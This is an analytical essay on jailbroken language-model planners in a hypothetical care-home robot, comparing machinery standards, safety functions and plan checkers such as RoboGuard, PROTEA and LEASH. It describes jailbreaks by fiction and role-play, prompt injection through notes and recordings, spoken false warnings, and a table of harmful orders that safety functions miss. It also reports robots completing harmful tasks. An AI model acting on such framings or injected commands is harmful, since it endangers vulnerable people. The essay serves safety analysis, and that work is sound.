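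The method would be useful for the care-home robot. A designer looking for triggering conditions might ask what a carer could innocently say that would make a healthy planner do something dangerous. "Drop Mr Hale's tea off, would you?" is an ordinary request, but a planner that took "drop" literally could open the gripper above his lap. The designer might never find this hazard by listing component failures. The gripper rule that would stop the visitor in the lounge would also prevent this accident.

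Machinery standards go further than road-vehicle standards on deliberate tampering, though. A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel so that the car detects hands is doing much the same as the carer who taped a fridge magnet over the lid switch. ISO 14119 requires the machine designer to plan for the magnet, but ISO 21448 would probably exclude the weight as a deliberate alteration. Many car designers would want to deal with it anyway.

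If a robot manufacturer adopted ISO 21448 unchanged, the standard's exclusions would rule out the case of the care-home visitor, which is doubtful under ISO 12100. The manufacturer would do better to adopt the search for triggering conditions without the exclusion of feature abuse.

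## Which harms a robot's safety functions stop when its planner is jailbroken

A robot manufacturer could reasonably reply to these gaps between the standards that a jailbroken planner may not matter much if separate safety functions limit the robot's speed and force and keep it clear of people, whatever the planner requests. The manufacturer cannot rely on the planner to refuse harmful instructions. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) notes that work from 2024 showed jailbreaks can make even commercial robots collide with people or block emergency exits.

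### The argument for leaving the planner out of certification

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, classifies AI systems by their role in safety functions. At usage level A1, the AI makes automated decisions within a safety system. At level D, it has no part in any safety function and cannot affect one, because the designer has kept the two apart and constrained the AI's behaviour. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system built at level D. An AI model predicts where leaking hydrogen will spread to help the operators, but a separate controller with conventional logic carries out the emergency shutdown. Existing methods of risk reduction are enough at level D, and the owner may update the model while the system is in use.

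The care-home robot's planner could qualify for level D if it had no way to change the safety controller's program or settings. The manufacturer would then certify the speed monitor and the protective stop, and could replace the language model every month without certifying them again. This is attractive because nobody would have to assign a failure rate to a language model.

ISO takes a similar approach in ISO/TR 22100-5, its 2021 technical report on machine learning in machinery. The report covers applications "designed to act within specific limits". It excludes AI that may act beyond its limits with unpredictable effects, and AI in safety sensors and other safety-related parts, according to iTeh's *CEN ISO/TR 22100-5:2022* (2022). A manufacturer could argue that independent safety functions set the limits for a planner that has none of its own.

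The argument is sound but limited, because level D means only that the planner cannot interfere with the safety functions. The planner may still cause harm that no safety function was designed to prevent.

### A jailbroken order meets the safety functions

ISO 10218-1:2025 describes the main functions for industrial robots. They include monitoring of speed, limits on the space the robot may enter, monitoring of its distance from people, and limits on power and force. The required reliability depends on the robot's class, as Hartmann and colleagues explain:

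| | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the arm | Up to 10 kg | Any robot that exceeds one or more Class I limits |
| Maximum force | 50 N | |
| Maximum speed | 250 mm/s | |
| Required performance level | PL b | PL d |
| Or safety integrity level | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |

Performance levels (PL), defined in ISO 13849-1, run from a to e and limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously. PL b allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, and PL d less than one per million hours. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 set PL d for all robots. The lower requirement for Class I makes sense when the moving arm is the main danger, since 50 newtons is about the weight of a 5 kg object. But hot tea can scald someone whatever the size of the arm carrying it.

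ISO 10218 does not cover the care-home robot, but its manufacturer could still apply the standard's limits. Suppose the robot's arm meets all three Class I limits and its base is limited to 0.5 metres per second. Someone jailbreaks the planner, which then orders the robot to drive into Mr Hale's armchair at 1.5 metres per second.

The speed limit takes effect first. The safety controller measures the wheel speed and stops the robot if the wheels exceed 0.5 metres per second. If the motion controller has already reduced the requested speed to the permitted limit, the robot keeps moving, but slowly.

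The separation monitor then compares the robot's distance from Mr Hale with a minimum. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, give the basic formula for placing a safeguard, from ISO 13855:

S = K × T + C

In the formula S = K × T + C, S is the minimum distance, K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the total time the machine needs to react and stop, and C allows for how far someone can reach before the sensor detects them. The standard sets K at 1,600 mm/s for a walking person. Because the care-home robot also moves, K must include its speed of 500 mm/s. If the robot needs half a second to react and stop and C is 200 mm, the minimum distance is (1,600 + 500) × 0.5 + 200 = 1,250 mm.

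When the robot is 1.25 metres from Mr Hale, the monitor triggers a protective stop and the brakes bring the robot to rest before it touches him. The monitor does this regardless of what anyone told the planner or why.

However, the robot cannot hand over a cup of tea from 1.25 metres away. It has to come within arm's reach, where the designer would have to rely on power and force limiting instead. *ANNIE* (2025) describes this as a mode that permits close physical interaction while keeping contact force within safe limits. For brief contact, ISO/TS 15066 relates the robot's speed to force or pressure limits using the moving mass, the contact area and the stiffness of the human body (*Physical AI*, 2026), but this calculation does not include the temperature of the tea.

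### Ten orders in the care home

Suppose the care-home robot has working limits on speed, separation, force and space, but no rule about when the gripper may open. A jailbroken planner might give any of the following orders.

| Order | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Race down a corridor past residents | Stopped | The speed limit applies to every journey |
| Drive into a resident's armchair | Stopped | The separation monitor triggers a protective stop |
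| Hit a resident with the arm | Stopped, except for a slow push | Speed and force limits apply |
| Drive off the top of the stairs | Stopped | The stairs are outside the permitted space |
| Empty a hot cup over a sleeping resident | Not stopped | The arm moves slowly and the gripper opens normally |
| Stand in a fire exit during an evacuation | Not stopped | A stationary robot exceeds no limit |
| Take one resident's tablets to another | Not stopped | The movements are those of an ordinary delivery |
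| Give ordinary tea to someone who can swallow only thickened drinks | Not stopped | The danger depends on who drinks it |
| Hold out a bread knife, blade first | Not stopped | The limits were set for the gripper, not the knife |
| Leave very hot soup on the edge of a table in an empty room | Not stopped | Nobody is in the monitored area |

The safety functions deal well with the first four orders, which are dangerous because of how or where the robot moves. The limits may still need adjusting, because a push of 50 newtons that might only annoy a factory worker could knock over a resident who is unsteady on her feet.

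The cup of tea is the clearest example of why slow movement isn't enough. If the gripper opens 30 cm above the resident, the tea lands at about 2.4 metres per second, almost ten times the Class I speed limit, even if the arm hasn't moved. A full mug weighs well under a kilogram, so the robot can hold it with far less than 50 newtons.

The knife is a problem because its contact area is small. A force of 50 newtons exerts 100 times as much pressure through a blade tip of one square millimetre as through a padded surface of one square centimetre.

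If a jailbroken planner parks a robot in a fire exit, the separation monitor can make matters worse, because it detects residents hurrying towards the door and keeps the robot where it is. The monitor also doesn't prevent harm from hot soup if the person harmed is not near the robot when it puts the bowl down. A resident with dementia, for example, might pull the bowl off the table a few minutes later.

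*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) makes the same distinction more generally, separating physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, falls and excessive force, from hazards that a robot can't recognize without understanding the situation. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) points out that classical robot safety often assumes a designer can fix the constraints in advance. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a collision-free path that ends with an electronic device in water.

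*HazardArena* (2026) tested a real robot arm whose AI model had learned only from safe tasks. The arm completed harmful versions of those tasks, such as mixing cleaning products or throwing away valuables, in 39.6% of trials, and the safe versions in 46.0%. Training the model to refuse harmful tasks reduced their completion rate to 0.4% without worsening its performance on the safe ones. But the tests used plain instructions, and a jailbreak is designed to get past that kind of training.

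The manufacturer can move some of the ten orders into the "stopped" group by conventional means. A rule that the gripper opens only when the cup rests on a surface would protect the sleeping resident, a lower serving temperature would make the tea and the soup less dangerous, and a locked cabinet would keep the tablets away from the robot. The order involving the thickened drink is much harder to stop, because a safety function would have to recognise the resident, have a record of what she can swallow and identify what is in the cup. That would probably require AI, and with AI inside a safety function the manufacturer could no longer rely on the argument for level D.

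### Robots without rated safety functions

The argument also assumes that the robot has safety functions of known reliability, which some robots on sale do not. Ding and colleagues at Siemens studied the Unitree G1 EDU, the humanoid that Laflamme showed how to take over by Bluetooth. They found that its onboard computer is not safety-rated and that no one has established how reliably the robot carries out a stop command.

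To test how far existing standards could help, the researchers built a conventional safety system around the robot in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain on the open side detected anyone who entered, and a safety-rated controller sent a wireless stop command. The researchers could assess this part by established methods, but not the robot's response to the command.

A conventional machine's safety response is usually simple. In a Siemens reference design, for example, two switches cut the power, with about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. The G1 could fall if it lost power, so it has to use its balancing software to make a controlled stop. If that software fails during the stop, the robot has no simpler safe state available.

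When Ding and colleagues interrupted the wireless connection, the G1 stopped without falling in all 12 trials, taking 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The result is encouraging, but 12 trials are far too few to establish a failure rate. They also calculated a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds for the whole system. A person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover about 1.8 metres in that time, more than the shorter side of the test area.

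The care-home robot has wheels and stays upright without power, which makes a protective stop much simpler. A humanoid bought for the same job might lack a rated stop and be unsafe to switch off. This matters more as sales grow. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection of about 82,000 humanoids shipped this year, up from about 2,500 in 2024. Some of them may have rated safety functions, but a buyer should ask for the performance level of each function instead of accepting a demonstration of the robot stopping for someone.

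### Checking the plan before the robot moves

Several research groups have tried to prevent the remaining harms by checking the planner's actions before the robot carries them out. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) bases its check on the ISO 12100 concepts of hazard, hazardous situation and harm. Such a check could allow a hot cup on the tray but not above someone's lap.

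The best-known defence is RoboGuard, from Ravichandran and colleagues. The designer writes general rules, such as not to harm anyone. A second language model, which never receives the user's prompt, applies those rules to a map of the robot's surroundings and generates specific constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must or must not happen over time. A conventional algorithm then checks the planner's proposed plan against these constraints and replaces it if it breaks them.

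Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including collisions with people, blocking an emergency exit and looking for a weapon. They wrote ten versions of each and ran them in three simulated environments, which gave 210 trials per attack. The results were:

- Without RoboGuard, the strongest attack succeeded in 92.3% of trials. With it, the figure was 2.3%.
- An attacker who could observe only what went into and came out of RoboGuard succeeded in 2.5% of trials. One who could also see its internal state and map succeeded in 5.2%.
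- On a real wheeled robot, the same kind of attack succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it, across 35 harmful requests.
- RoboGuard did not block any of the safe tasks.

A proof shows that RoboGuard's final plan always satisfies the constraints, but not that the constraints are right, because a language model writes them. In some simulated trials, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. Without the model's step-by-step reasoning, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, which in the care home would have to include the facts that the cup was hot and that someone was asleep underneath it.

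Even a 2.5% success rate is high if an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

Independent tests of RoboGuard were less favourable. Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJailBench*, drew up 18 categories of harm from ISO 10218, ISO/TS 15066, Asimov's laws of robotics and reports of real incidents. A language model extracted candidate categories from the standards, and human experts then revised them:

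- **Movement and contact:** collisions with people, collisions with other robots, collisions with objects, excessive force or pressure, unsafe motion, and trapping or crushing.
- **Information:** unauthorised recording, misuse of data, unauthorised sharing and unauthorised storage.
- **Conduct towards people:** discrimination, deception or manipulation, pornography and hateful conduct.
- **Crime and public order:** public disruption, terrorism or weaponisation, theft and trespassing.

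A robot's conventional safety functions mainly address the six categories in the first group, though a limit on where the robot can move could also prevent some trespassing. Scalding someone with tea has no obvious category, although "weaponisation" might cover it. This may be because the ISO documents focus on the robot's movement and the force of contact.

Yeke and colleagues wrote five pairs of instructions for each category, with one harmful and one harmless instruction in each pair, and matched each pair to an image of a plausible scene. The harmless instructions are useful because a planner that refused everything would score well on safety but be useless as a robot. They also added paired instructions to 500 images from existing datasets. Their main target was a preview version of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which they tested with four published attacks.

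On the 90 pairs written for the benchmark, the undefended model rejected 52.5% of the attacks on average. With RoboGuard, it rejected 65.0% and accepted all the harmless instructions. With a safety prompt from Google, it rejected only 56.7%. RoboGuard cut the success rate of the kind of attack its designers had used from 81.1% to 31.1%, but it made no difference to the most effective attack, which succeeded 94.4% of the time.

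This is partly because RoboGuard checks a plan written as a series of robot commands. Yeke and colleagues found that words such as "boiling" and "violently" sometimes disappeared when the system turned an instruction into commands. "Serve the boiling tea" might become "serve the tea", which looks harmless.

In the benchmark, the model received a single still image and only had to accept or refuse the instruction, so the results may overstate the physical danger. RoboGuard may also have been at a disadvantage because it needed maps and rules that the researchers had to supply.

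PROTEA, a plan checker from Binghamton University, looks for harm spread over several steps. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it. The checker removes irrelevant objects from the scene description, then has a language model judge one action at a time while it records how each object has changed.

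The researchers tested PROTEA on HarmPlan, a dataset they made from 750 harmless household plans and 91 harmful behaviours. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method, in which the language model reads the whole plan at once. The six models they tried caught between 51% and 96% of the harmful plans this way.

PROTEA substantially helped the models that had missed the most, but caused more false alarms in the others. With Grok-3-mini, for example, the share of flagged plans that were harmful fell from 93% to 69%, and the model caught no more harmful plans than before. Some models flagged plans in which a robot approached a rubbish bin or turned a light back on. In a care home, staff would soon look for a way to switch off a checker that kept interrupting routine work.

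All the models were worst at detecting the loss of important items. In a demonstration on a real robot arm, the harmful plan ended with a medicine container in the bin. Each movement would have been acceptable with an empty container, so neither a force limit nor a quick look at the plan is likely to catch the harm.

The models in PROTEA's tests are now fairly old, but newer ones still cause harm without a checker. In November 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported tests of six recent models that controlled robot arms directly. Harm rates, which included potential harm such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, ranged from 9% to 77%. The tasks included dangerous requests and misleading written instructions, but not specially designed jailbreaks.

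The LEASH defence checks the request, each proposed action and certain irreversible steps against current camera images. It pauses the robot before the gripper opens or anything is poured, which is when the care-home robot needs a check. In simulation, it reduced GPT-6 Astra's harm rate from 11.2% to zero over 276 runs and added less than 2% to the time taken. With LEASH, GPT-6 Luna still caused harm in 12.7% of runs, partly because it moved the arm unsteadily. On the real robot, four of the five models tested caused no harm with LEASH, but each had only 13 runs, so the true harm rate could still be as high as about one in five.

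LEASH's checks also receive the user's instruction, so a jailbreak might influence the checker as well as the planner. RoboGuard avoids this by keeping the user's words away from the model that writes its constraints. A manufacturer could combine LEASH's timing with RoboGuard's separation, but the resulting checker would still depend on AI and have no performance level. It could add to the gripper rule's protection without replacing the rule.

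### Spoken warnings that halt the robot

Making a planner more cautious can make it easier to halt with false warnings. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, found that short spoken safety warnings can halt a robot that has no reason to stop. This needs no jailbreak, because the model is responding to a plausible warning as its developers intended.

The tests covered four models in a simulated home robot, with seven sets of standing instructions. Under instructions to treat sound as trustworthy, the five most effective phrases stopped the robot in 68% of trials on average. Telling the model to distrust everything it heard reduced this to 12%, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine spoken warnings. None of the seven sets of instructions reliably prevented false stops while preserving the response to real danger.

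Some robots that didn't stop still did little useful work. With the distrustful instructions, one model halted in only 10% of trials but failed to get on with its task in 98%, usually because it kept acknowledging the warning. This failure rate was 31.5 percentage points higher than without a false warning.

A false alarm can cause harm if it stops the robot in a fire exit, and a compromised speech-recognition service could halt every robot that uses it. A false alarm that only delays a cup of tea is a minor problem, and anyone close enough to speak to the robot could also stand in its way. Steinberg and Gal recommend treating sound as an untrusted input and not relying on the language model alone to decide whether a warning is real. They suggest verifying the speaker's voice before the words reach the model, although a care home would also want the robot to respond to a frightened visitor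 whose voice it doesn't recognize.

For the care-home robot, a reasonable compromise would be to let anyone's voice pause it for a few seconds, and to keep the emergency stop button and proximity sensors independent of speech. The robot could resume once its sensors showed the way was clear. A false warning would delay the robot only briefly, but a resident who called out about something the sensors could not detect, such as tea that was too hot, would have only those few seconds to get help or reach the button.

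## Whether a planner jailbreak is misuse, attack or design weakness

Safety functions and plan checkers do not stop every harmful order, so the manufacturer still has to decide which of its engineers should deal with people who jailbreak the planner. Under the standards' definitions, the answer depends on who the jailbreaker is. None of these definitions mentions a jailbreak, so the classifications of the five cases here are inferences from the wording, and a standards committee could reasonably disagree with some of them.

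### Five people and one robot

Mr Hale, who is bored, tells the care home's robot that they are in a Western and that it is the barman, who has to slide drinks along the bar. The planner has instructions to set every cup down gently, but the robot follows the story and slides a full mug of coffee into his neighbour's lap. This is reasonably foreseeable misuse under ISO 12100, because the designer did not intend it but could have predicted that a bored resident would do something like it. It is not an attack under ISO/TR 22100-4, which defines an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorised access (ISO, 2018), because Mr Hale has permission to talk to the robot. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes people who give AI systems hostile input out of curiosity or for amusement as a grey area. If ISO 21448 applied to robots, the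 prank might also be feature abuse, though it is debatable whether it "clearly" violates the intended use of a machine that serves drinks.

A carer with a grudge tells the robot a similar story to scald a resident. The carer has an account and is allowed to order drinks, so this is not an attempt at unauthorised access. It may not count as misuse either. The definition of misuse has no test of motive, but ISO/TR 22100-4 puts intentional abuse outside ISO 12100. It is not corruption as the draft of EN 50742 defines it, because the carer has not changed any software or settings. It fits the description of feature abuse well, but that category is only a reason for leaving an act out of a standard. The carer knows the residents' routines and can try again on every shift, yet no definition clearly requires the manufacturer to do anything about it.

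The visitor's case in the lounge depends largely on who the home allows to give the robot orders. If anyone may, the visitor is in the same position as the carer. If only staff and residents may, the visitor is arguably attempting to gain unauthorised access to a service, even if the only restriction is a notice on the tray. The definition seems to let that notice turn the same sentence into an attack, which is an odd result.

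If another person leaves a note on the kitchen counter for the robot's camera to read, or a recording playing in the lounge for its microphone to pick up, "misuse" is a poor description, because that person is not operating the robot in any ordinary sense. "Attack" is a better one, because the person gets the robot to accept a command that they have no permission to give. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) treats a successful prompt injection as a security breach. The injection may also count as corruption if the planner saves the instruction, for example as a resident's preference. But if a cook on television says "now tip it all out" and the robot obeys, nobody has misused or attacked the robot.

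The last person sits in the car park and logs in with a carer's stolen password. This is unauthorised access under any definition, as are the Bluetooth hijacks of commercial robots described in Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI*. The intruder has attacked the robot even if they only send its planner a persuasive order, but that doesn't corrupt the robot as changing its safety settings would.

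| Who does it | Misuse (ISO 12100) | Attack (ISO/TR 22100-4) | Corruption (draft EN 50742) | Feature abuse (ISO 21448, by analogy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident playing a trick | Yes | No | No | Possibly |
| Permitted user who wants to hurt someone | Doubtful | No | No | Yes |
| Visitor who speaks to the robot to cause harm | Doubtful | Only if the home restricts who may give orders | No | Yes |
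| Someone who leaves text or sound | Probably not | Probably | Only if the planner stores it | Unclear, but excluded anyway as a cybersecurity threat |
| Intruder with stolen credentials | No | Yes | Only if software, settings or stored data change | Unclear, but excluded anyway as a cybersecurity threat |

A broader definition of attack would change the second and third rows. Certifico's preview of the third draft of ISO 12100 has a definition of cybersecurity that covers "unauthorized access or attack", which suggests that an attack need not involve unauthorised access. A note to the definition mentions "misdirection of the intended function". Serving drinks is the robot's intended function, and both the carer and the visitor misdirect it. If the final standard keeps this note, it may be the best basis in a machinery standard for treating a malicious spoken order as an attack.

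### The case for misuse

Jailbreaking is foreseeable because it is easy. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes how researchers got several AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things using ordinary text, without tampering with the hardware. The robots refused blunt orders to hit someone but complied when the researchers presented their requests as fiction. Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, wrote the article for the general public, so a manufacturer could hardly say that only specialists know about jailbreaking.

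Several neighbouring fields already treat some deliberate acts as misuse. Machinery designers have to plan for people who defeat interlocks. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 added the interlock standard, ISO 14119, to its normative references. IEC TS 63074 (IEC, 2023) calls the physical bypass of a safety control "foreseeable misuse" but leaves the subject to other standards. The *In Compliance Magazine* article "When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?" explains that manufacturers in the United States can be liable for foreseeable misuse, and even for foreseeable alteration of the product.

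For medical devices, a manufacturer may have to consider a user who deliberately departs from normal use if the manufacturer has reasonable means of controlling the risk, according to Medtec China, a trade site. Applied to the care-home robot, this test would depend on what the manufacturer can do about a spilled drink. The manufacturer can find that out, and it wouldn't need to know what the speaker wants, which it can't know.

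In *BADROBOT*, a paper on jailbreaking robot arms, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) propose making the safety standards ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 part of the certification of embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical body. They do not expect any measure to be perfect, but think each would make it harder to use robots for harm. They also call for continued human oversight and for new standards where necessary.

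Zhang and colleagues do not call jailbreaks misuse, but their proposal implies that safety certification should help address them. Certification would help most with robots that have no rated safety functions, but a protective stop alone would not prevent the tea from harming the sleeping resident.

A critic of the misuse view could say that designers can predict that people will play with the robot, but not what they will say to it.

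However, the planner's designer only needs to foresee that it will sometimes order the gripper to release a hot cup in the wrong place, not the exact words that lead to the order. Similarly, the designer of the tray lid had to foresee that someone would fool the switch, but not that they would use a fridge magnet.

The objection that ISO's machinery safety committee deliberately left out intentional abuse is harder to answer. Planning for playful residents protects people from malicious users only when both would give the robot the same order. Mr Hale's game gives the designer a reason to control how the robot releases cups, and that control would also thwart the malicious carer. But the designer would have no such reason to plan for someone who tells the robot to swap two residents' tablets, because few people would do that for fun.

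### The case for attack

Most AI researchers who classify jailbreaks seem to treat them as attacks, as NIST does. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, discuss jailbreaks under "purposeful or malicious harm" and put accidental harm under a separate heading. Lin and colleagues also distinguish by intent, and they count malicious insiders as adversaries, a group that would include the carer.

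The main argument for this view is that an attacker adapts. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to trigger a failure every time, even if it happens by accident only once in a million times. If the care-home robot takes 200 orders a day and one in a million happens to contain wording that makes the planner pour a drink over someone, that would happen by accident about once in 14 years. A person who has discovered the wording can make it happen whenever they give the robot an order.

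Qi and colleagues describe the difference as one between two mathematical problems. Let L(d, x) be the harm done when a robot with design d receives order x. A safety engineer looks for the design that minimises the average harm over the orders people normally give:

minimise over d: E[L(d, x)]

A security engineer assumes that an opponent will choose the worst order available, and looks for the design that limits the harm from that one:

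minimise over d: max over x of L(d, x)

A design can perform very well on average but badly in the worst case. Developers commonly train language models to refuse harmful requests by collecting many examples and making the model less likely to comply with them. Qi and colleagues regard this as an attempt to improve the average case. It works well against the requests people usually make, but an attacker will look for one the examples don't cover.

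Lin and colleagues illustrate the same difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a number calculated from the message, so that the receiver notices if noise has changed a letter. A checksum does not protect against someone who alters the message on purpose, because that person can calculate a new one to match. To guard against deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

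It is less obvious what a jailbreak compromises, since the carer has not altered any file. Qi and colleagues argue that the guardrail, meaning whatever is supposed to make the model refuse, is a part of the system whose integrity matters. A jailbreak stops the guardrail from working, so it is a security failure even if the files are intact. This is a good reply to a security team that tries to send the case back because no cybersecurity property was compromised.

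However, a guardrail failure can be trivial. Persuading the robot to tell a rude joke breaks its guardrail just as much as persuading it to scald a resident. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that security work sometimes focuses less on the type of harm that follows. A manufacturer that left jailbreaks entirely to its security team might therefore spend a lot of effort on the robot's speech and too little on making sure it handles hot tea safely.

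It is also difficult to use intent to decide who does the work. The designer chooses a gripper long before anyone speaks to the robot, and cannot know whether that person will be joking. Even Lin and colleagues, who want a clear boundary, say that misuse often lies where safety and security meet. A robot that withstands a determined attacker will usually also withstand Mr Hale, so a security engineer could argue that there is no need to know the motive. But protection designed for that attacker, such as a PIN before every drink, may be too much for everyone else in the building.

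Manufacturers may also prefer to call a jailbreak an "attack", something an outsider did to their product, because this could reduce their liability if they are sued. Qi and colleagues note that if a company in the United States follows best practice on guardrails and a user gets round them, the user's action may break the legal link between the company and the harm. The law on this is unsettled.

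### The case for design weakness

A design weakness is in the product before anyone exploits it. On this view, the carer's story shows that the robot will release hot tea above a person if the planner commands it to, and the manufacturer should have dealt with that regardless of who was likely to discover it.

The vocabulary of machinery safety gives this some support. The third draft of ISO 12100 defines a fault as an "inability to perform as required, due to an internal state", which can result from a deficiency in specification or design. A language model that accepts the carer's story is in the state in which the manufacturer shipped it. If the manufacturer has written down that the robot must not release hot drinks above people, a robot that releases one there is arguably faulty even though no part has broken. Without a written requirement, it is much harder to say what the robot failed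 to do.

Feng and colleagues note that an instruction with no harmful words may also lead to a hazardous action. Barez gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where the movement is the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. In the *HazardArena* tests, the robot arm completed harmful tasks when given plain instructions, without any attack.

A manufacturer can measure how much of the problem is due to attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests a model on a plainly worded harmful request, then on the same request rewritten with a jailbreak technique. Suppose the planner accepts 5 of 100 harmful orders in plain words and 45 after rewriting. The first 5 are a weakness that any resident could run into. The increase of 40 percentage points is the effect of the jailbreak technique. The benchmark also separates hazards from attacks, so a violent crime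 is a hazard and a role-play that induces the model to help with it is an attack. On those definitions, a manufacturer can call the tea a hazard and the carer's story an attack.

This view appeals to lawyers who sue AI companies. In *Product Liability and Safety*, the lawyers Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) write that claimants in the United States usually argue that the harm came from a design choice and not from misuse. Their account doesn't show that the claimants are right. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, puts much of the responsibility on the developers of the most advanced models. Its model bill on product liability argues that these developers are best placed to prevent harm because only they have access to the training data, test results and controls.

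The best objection to calling vulnerability to jailbreaks a defect is that nobody knows how to build a language model that always refuses harmful requests. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, calls it impractical to prevent sophisticated users from misusing models and describes guardrails as modestly effective at best. If this vulnerability is a defect, every robot with a language-model planner is defective, and the word no longer distinguishes careless manufacturers from careful ones.

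The objection is convincing about the model but less so about the robot. Educated Guesswork recommends working on the consequences of misuse instead, and a robot produces many of these through parts that the manufacturer designs, such as the gripper and the wheels. Barez wants safety layers that do not depend on the AI being right, including a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. *Physical AI* adds that tests of a guardrail are evidence about one component, whereas conformity with a standard depends on the whole robot in its working conditions. It seems fair to call a robot badly designed if a simple rule about cups would have prevented the injury, but not just because someone found a new way to fool its planner.

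Some harms have no such simple remedy, as with the resident who can swallow only thickened drinks. The manufacturer could still limit the robot's intended use by specifying that staff serve that resident's drinks. If the manufacturer had considered the danger and let the robot serve everyone anyway, it would be hard to blame the result entirely on the person who lied to the planner.

### Why not blame the hammer?

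*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* quotes a reader who argues that making cars, ladders and knives "robust to misuse" is not the manufacturer's job, and that holding manufacturers liable for misuse ignores the agency of the people who use their products. The author once agreed but now thinks that many so-called user errors are really design problems.

The argument is strong in the lounge, where the visitor is standing beside a sleeping resident and a cup of hot tea, and could pick up the cup without the robot's help. Persuading the robot takes several minutes and might not work. If every care home already contains kettles and stairs, it is not obvious that a robot with a tray makes the resident much less safe.

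But a person with a hammer has to choose the target, be there and swing it. The care-home robot does much of this itself, since someone can tell it the result they want and the planner works out which cup to fetch and how to reach the bedroom. The person who left the note on the kitchen counter may have gone home by the time the robot reads it. The intruder with the stolen password may never have entered the building, and could send the same order to robots in several care homes. A resident who cannot leave a wheelchair or lift a full teapot could also use the robot to hurt someone in another room.

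The robot may also get closer to people than an attacker could. Staff would probably stop a stranger with a hammer from walking into a bedroom at night, but they expect the robot to go in to bring someone a drink.

A hammer's manufacturer can do little to make it safer, whereas the gripper rule would make the robot safer and still let it serve tea. This is a good reason to expect more of the robot's manufacturer even in the lounge, where the robot adds little to what the visitor could do anyway. The case for requiring expensive protection is stronger when the robot gives someone reach they would otherwise lack, as it does for the intruder and the person who leaves a note.

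None of the definitions of misuse or attack depends on how much the machine adds to what a person could do without it. A designer could still assess this for each harmful order, which would help separate orders that warrant a new safety function from those that only replace a simpler way of doing the same harm.

### Who should be responsible?

Some researchers think jailbroken robots need their own category. Feng and colleagues divide robot safety into three stages, each adding to the previous one. Functional safety concerns faults in components, physical safety concerns contact between robots and people, and behavioural safety concerns hazards that come from a robot's own decisions in a world it only partly observes. They list jailbreaks among the typical risks of behavioural safety. They also argue that the safety of embodied AI should be a separate field, because neither robot safety nor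 the safety of language-model agents covers what happens when words lead to irreversible actions.

*Open questions in physical AI safety*, a post on an AI discussion forum, makes a blunter version of the argument. It says that current work guards the wrong layer, because it keeps robots from bumping into people but leaves the model's decisions unguarded. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson say that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact, and give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. Their claim about the standards is exaggerated, because ISO 12100 also covers burns and poisoning, but it is closer to the truth for the numerical limits in robot standards.

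The better argument for a new category is that the existing ones let companies, as well as safety and security teams, pass responsibility to each other. Even if both teams accept that the planner should have refused, the robot's manufacturer can blame the company that trained the model. That company's contract may return the liability to the manufacturer, since the Future of Life Institute says that developers of advanced models routinely disclaim liability and shift it to businesses further down the supply chain. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) also finds that liability is unclear when a failure involves several interactions between people, robots and their surroundings.

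Regulators have not clearly settled the matter either. Perlo and colleagues say that someone still has to work out which regulator should deal with AI-controlled robots. They think it is unrealistic to expect laboratories that now test materials and locking mechanisms to evaluate these robots, and they want new tests to include resistance to jailbreaking. Genorma's *prEN 50742* gives an early scope for EN 50742 that included malicious actions by third parties and described the subject as overlapping with cybersecurity but not identical to it. This suggests that the drafters saw the difficulty, although the later draft's definition of corruption leaves out most spoken orders.

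A new category would require experts to agree on another set of definitions, which could take years, and would add a third team to disputes within the company over who is responsible for what. ISO 21448, one of the standards that Feng and colleagues name as starting points for behavioural safety, excludes both cybersecurity threats and feature abuse, so a manufacturer could adopt the new category and still leave out the carer.

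Supporters could reply that general duties often fail until someone names the particular danger. For example, Qi and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk management framework for medical devices, but had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. The example supports naming jailbreaks explicitly, but it does not show that they need a separate category, because cybersecurity became part of the existing approval process.

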